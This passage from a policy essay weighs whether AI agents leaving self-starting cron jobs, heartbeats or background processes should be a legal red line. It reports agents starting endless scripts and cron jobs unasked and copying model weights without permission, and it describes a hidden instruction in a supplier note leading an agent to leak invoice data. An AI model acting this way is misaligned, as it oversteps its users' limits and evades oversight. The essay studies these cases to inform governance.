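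The closest published version of this line is the weaker of the two preferences from Kochar and colleagues, under which an agent may stay but not start anything unasked, even monitoring or reminders. It is a setting for each user to choose, not a ban. Its exception for activity "necessary for its persistence" would be risky in a law, since a vendor could argue that its agent needs a heartbeat to stay available.

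### The case for the line

When an agent needs a new request for each run, a person can stop the task by not asking again. If Ana buys her ticket on Tuesday, she won't ask for another price check on Wednesday. With a cron job, she has to remember that it exists and know how to remove it. People often forget things like this, so a rule that makes forgetting safe is valuable.

Unattended actions also accumulate. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to break OpenClaw agents that had email, chat accounts and an unrestricted command line. One researcher asked an agent called Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and then watch the file. Ash started two background scripts that looped endlessly and announced "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash said that they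 would waste resources and that the processes would be hard to kill later, but it left both scripts running.

In another test, a researcher told two agents to reply to each other's messages. They kept doing so for at least nine days, and one of them added a cron job to check for new messages indefinitely. The exchange used only about 60,000 tokens, less than a tenth of what a model-driven version of Ana's price check would use in a day. But two brief requests had left three permanent additions on the owners' servers.

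The same study also has some contrary evidence. When the researcher asked Ash to watch for file changes until there were none, it stopped after about three minutes. The agents also rarely used heartbeats or cron jobs to pursue goals without explicit instructions from a person. Unreliable schedulers may partly explain this, and newer models may behave differently.

Another advantage is that an inspector can list schedules and processes. *Synergy* keeps every scheduled item as an explicit record with its own trigger, partly to stop background activity from building up unnoticed. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), which examines the code of several agents, describes one, GAIA, whose instructions separate remembered intentions from reminders that can wake it. Some developers therefore already use much the same distinction as the rule.

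Users don't always get such a list, though. In October, Kochar and colleagues audited 30 AI products from 18 companies. Of the 25 products where the question applied, 14 had a documented way to pause or delete scheduled and background tasks. Only 11 of 28 products had a documented way to revoke an agent's access and clear its working state. The audit covers only what companies document, so it doesn't show whether the controls work.

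A list of jobs also has limits as evidence. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026) points out that OpenClaw's controls on timing and frequency don't reveal whether an attacker has compromised a recurring job. This is a problem for a rule that permits only safe jobs, but it matters less for a flat ban, because the inspector only has to check that the list is empty.

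### Backups, alarms and assistants

A flat ban would also remove things people ask for. An alarm clock is useful because it goes off without a new request, and people who have to start each backup themselves will probably forget to do it.

If the ban applied only to what agents leave behind, people could still schedule their own backups. But if Ana asks an agent to schedule one, it writes the same line in cron's list that she would have written. A law that made her type the line herself would do little more than ensure that she knew about the job.

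The conflict is sharper for personal assistants sold on their ability to act unasked. OpenAI launched one kind, called dots, on 29 September. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working after its user closes the chat. People want this because, as *Work Agents* points out, someone or something has to decide when to act on unfinished work. An assistant that waits for a request can't warn its user about a forgotten deadline.

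These products usually limit what an agent may do unasked:

- The research that dots do between conversations is read-only, as Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, reports.
- Meta's assistant Muse pursues goals over time but seeks permission before it sends messages or makes purchases, according to *Avatar Intelligence* (2026).
- At OpenAI, the sales team's agent researches new customers and puts draft emails in a salesperson's inbox.

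In each case, the person decides at the step with consequences instead of at the start.

*GenericAgent* (2026) goes further and makes the user's absence the trigger. In one overnight test, a session began because the user had been away for more than 30 minutes, and the agent chose its own tasks. Although the agent clearly started itself, its policy allowed only inspection, reports, new tools and reversible maintenance, and ruled out payments, publication and destructive changes. If the agent kept to that policy, its work that night was probably less dangerous than many things a user might request directly.

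*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) raises the general objection that duration does not by itself measure danger, since a long-running process may be tightly constrained and a brief action can have lasting consequences. Whether an agent starts without a new request is not in itself a measure of danger either. The proposed rule would prohibit a timer that reads the weather but allow an agent to empty a bank account during a session its user had opened.

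A defender of the rule can answer that limits on single actions don't always work. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, and both the tool and the recipient are permitted. An agent that works for weeks without a new request can take many such steps. This is a good reason to track what unattended agents do over time, but it doesn't justify banning simple timers such as alarm clocks.

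### Memory entries, logins and copied weights

The rule would not cover some serious risks, such as planted memories. It would permit a memory file because the file can't open a session, but the planted memories in the *Trojan Hippo* tests took effect when the user opened one.

It seems better to keep the rule limited to what can start an agent, and to deal with memory separately. If lawmakers widened the rule to cover any action that nobody asked for, an inspector would have to compare each of an agent's actions with its user's requests instead of simply counting jobs.

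Saved logins raise a similar problem. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns against equating memory with lasting authority. Under the rule, Ana's agent could leave a saved railway password on the disk for the next agent to use. The stricter preference from Kochar and colleagues would also remove the agent's access.

If the rule has to stand alone, its worst omission is copied model weights. They count as stored data, so an agent could copy a dangerous model to a rented machine without breaking the rule. Other laws should arguably deal with this, and proposals for AI red lines do usually list self-replication separately. But "stored data is allowed" would then have to mean only that this rule does not prohibit it. Otherwise, someone could read it as permission to keep stolen weights.

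### What counts as a new human request?

Our definition so far is strict because a request for a whole series doesn't count as a new request for each run. Every hourly check of Ana's ticket is therefore self-starting.

Kochar and colleagues are more lenient. In one of their prototypes, a travel platform turns on fare tracking by itself, and the agent needs the user's approval unless the user has already allowed it. By that standard, Ana's request on Monday would cover the week. The standard usefully separates a check she asked for from one that nobody asked for.

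However, old approvals go out of date. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review that found a permission set in advance may not fit a later context. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) similarly criticizes "always allow" settings, which reduce interruptions but silently widen what the user trusts.

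Software can help a little. The coding agents Codex and Copilot CLI separate a one-off approval from permission for a session or longer, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), so a record could show which kind the user gave. GAIA's scheduler checks a task's status before running it, and GAIA instructs obsolete background runs to stop. These checks would work if Ana had marked the ticket as bought, but not if she had bought it at the station and told nobody, because the assistant would have no way of knowing.

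**Requests from outsiders.** A request should count only if it comes from someone with authority over the agent. If anyone's message counted, an attacker could supply the request that makes an action lawful. In the tests by Shapira and colleagues, people who did not own the agents made the requests that led to endless loops. A customer's email that starts a shop's agent is a request in the ordinary sense, but it should be treated as an event. The agent is then self-starting, even though both the customer and the shop want it to answer. This is awkward, but it reflects the fact that nobody at the shop sees the email before the agent acts on it.

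If a click counts as a request, vendors can satisfy the rule by asking for more clicks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the company also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

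The testers were not working on their own files, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and Anthropic was arguing for its own alternative to prompts. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the request. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the script run whatever code it contains.

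Better prompts do help. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny agents' requests, half of which broke the user's original instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
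| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from stating the combined effect is uncertain, because the interval around the adjusted difference includes zero. Reviewers with the best screen still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests and took about twice as long as those with the shortest prompt.

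With hourly prompts from Monday evening to Friday night, Ana would have to click about a hundred times, and she would probably stop reading the prompts by Tuesday. The proposed rule depends on each request giving her a real chance to decline, and complying with it this way would take that chance away.

Anthropic now lets a classifier, a second model that screens each command, replace most of these clicks by default. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that testers usually approved. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) objects that users of commercial agents often have to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they barely control. A request also does more than give someone a chance to notice danger, which the classifier did better. It shows that the person still wants the work done. A classifier can judge that looking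 up a fare is harmless, but it can't tell whether Ana still needs the ticket.

A workable definition would therefore ask for fewer and better decisions. A person with authority over the agent would have to see what will run, what it can reach and when it will stop. That approval could cover a series up to the stated end. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them, compared with 3 percent of single prompts, which suggests that people do think when the question is about a whole piece of work. (Some of those rejections are surely about style or taste and have nothing to do with safety.)

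### Four rules and ten leftovers

The definition affects which leftovers a rule would cover, so we compare the proposed rule with some alternatives. We drew up these four rules and the verdicts on them ourselves rather than taking them from a published proposal.

- The processes-only ban prohibits any running process that an agent leaves when its task ends.
- The broad ban is the proposed rule, with the strict definition of a new request. It prohibits every trigger and process left behind.
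- The narrow ban covers only triggers and processes that wake or run a model. Such an item may stay if it has both human approval, in the sense just described, and an end date.
- Graded duties prohibit nothing outright. An agent must list the data it leaves and show its user any text that later sessions will load automatically. A trigger also needs the name of the person who asked for it, an end date and a list of permitted actions. A running process needs all of this and a log, and stops after a day unless someone renews it.

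Among the ten test items, Ana asked for the reminder, which displays a line of text tomorrow morning, and the nightly script, which backs up her photos and has no end date. She switched on the heartbeat without setting an end date. The webhook opens a model session whenever anyone emails her, and she approved it for a month. Nobody approved the self-renewing job, which starts a model that schedules its own next run. The web server shows an unfinished website and contains no model. The agent copied the weights to a rented machine without permission, and nothing there loads them.

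| Item | What should happen | Processes-only ban | Broad ban | Narrow ban | Graded duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report file | Stay | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Memory entry, found by search | Stay | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Auto-loaded rule file | Stay once its user has seen it | Stays unseen | Stays unseen | Stays unseen | Stays once shown |
| One-off reminder | Stay | Stays | Goes | Stays | Stays |
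| Nightly backup script | Stay | Stays | Goes | Stays | Lapses unless renewed |
| Heartbeat that wakes a model | Stay only with an end date | Stays without one | Goes | Goes unless dated | Goes unless dated |
| Webhook, open to any sender | Stay with limits on its actions | Stays without limits | Goes | Stays without limits | Stays with limits |
| Self-renewing job | Go | Stays | Goes | Goes | Goes, as nobody asked for it |
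| Background web server | Stay for a short time | Goes at once | Goes at once | Stays | Stops after a day |
| Copied weights | Go | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay, once listed |

The processes-only ban gives the result we wanted for four of the ten items. It shuts down the web server, even though Ana may still be looking at her new site, and leaves the heartbeat and the self-renewing job in place. It would also encourage agents to replace looping scripts with cron jobs, which are harder to remove.

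The broad ban matches our verdict on only three items, because it treats the reminder and the backup like the job that nobody approved. Its one advantage over the narrow ban is that it removes the webhook, which lets any stranger start a model and supply its input text.

The narrow ban gives the same result in six cases. It keeps the backup and the reminder and removes the self-renewing job, but approval and an end date don't limit what the webhook's model might do before that date. The rule would also need a maximum period, or an agent could propose an end date decades away. The date would have to apply to the whole chain of runs, because each run in a self-renewing job seems to have its own end.

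Another weakness, not shown in the table, is that the narrow ban leaves out plain scripts, even destructive ones like Yung-Hsun Lin's. Criminal law covered Lin's script, but neither the offence in his case nor the narrow ban would cover a careless script that bought Ana a new ticket every hour.

Graded duties agree on eight items, the most of the four, though a different choice of items could change the score. The two errors are the backup and the copied weights. If Ana overlooks the renewal notice, the backup stops saving her photos, and she may not find out until her disk fails. An end date is a good safeguard only for a job that can stop without causing harm. The copied weights have the lightest duty because they are stored data.

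This second error comes from grading duties by kind. The harmless web server faces stricter requirements than the heartbeat, and both face stricter requirements than a stolen model. It would be more sensible to make duties stricter the more an item could do, and to use its kind mainly to choose safeguards. For example, a time limit suits a trigger, while a file needs someone to read it.

### What a red line needs

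A red line is stricter than an ordinary regulation, and several groups have published criteria for one. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by members of its council on the future of AI, gives three: the prohibited behaviour should be well defined and measurable, violations should be severe and obviously unacceptable, and the line should apply consistently across contexts, places and times. The Global Call for AI Red Lines likewise asks for "clear and verifiable" lines against risks that everyone finds unacceptable.

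*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends making a line clear by identifying behaviour that is definitely acceptable and behaviour that is definitely not, then using specific cases to narrow the grey area between them. According to the post, this should be easier for self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, than for power-seeking. Once the line is clear, developers have to prove that their systems will not cross it.

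Global Partners Digital (2026) offers a useful test, which reserves red lines for harms that are inherent in a system's purpose and that no safeguard can sufficiently reduce. Under this test, a harm that better design or oversight can reduce calls for some other kind of rule.

None of these sources discusses cron jobs or heartbeats, so we applied their criteria to the four rules ourselves. The processes-only ban is clear and easy to check, but it would cover a forgotten web server, which is not a severe harm. The broad ban is nearly as clear and easy to check, at least on a machine that an inspector can search. With a cloud agent, as Kochar and colleagues note, the user has to trust the company. The broad ban also fails the test of obvious unacceptability, since most people would be surprised to learn that a reminder crossed a red line.

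The narrow ban comes closer to the right line, but it is harder to check. An inspector has to follow each command to find out whether it starts a model, and then decide whether someone really approved it. The ban clearly allows a nightly backup script and clearly forbids a model that keeps scheduling itself without anyone's approval. Many cases are less clear because the approval is old, the description is vague or the end date is too far away.

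Developers might find the narrow ban easier to comply with than most red lines. The OECD post expresses doubt that they can prove what a language model will never do. But a scheduler is ordinary software, and it can reject any job that would wake a model but has no approval or end date. Engineers could thoroughly test that the scheduler rejects such jobs, or perhaps prove that it always will. The guarantee would cover only that scheduler, so developers would also have to keep the agent from using cron or similar tools.

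Even so, the narrow ban fails Global Partners Digital's test. An end date, a stop button or a spending limit can fix the problems with most unattended jobs, so the harm is not inherent in starting without a new request. Graded duties are not a red line, because they permit everything on conditions. On these criteria, the ability to start without a new request is a sensible threshold for imposing duties but not for an absolute ban.

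A red line might still be justified for one kind of self-starting leftover, a job that starts a model and reinstalls itself after someone with authority has removed it. End dates and stop buttons would be little use because the agent would undo them. This behavior is also simple to test for, by removing the job and seeing whether it returns.

Some cases would still be borderline. OpenClaw retries some jobs after a restart and catches up on others, so a user who only restarted the program might think they had removed a job and that it had come back. The line would have to apply only to jobs that the user had deleted with the proper control. Vendors would then have to provide such a control, and many products in the October audit did not document one.
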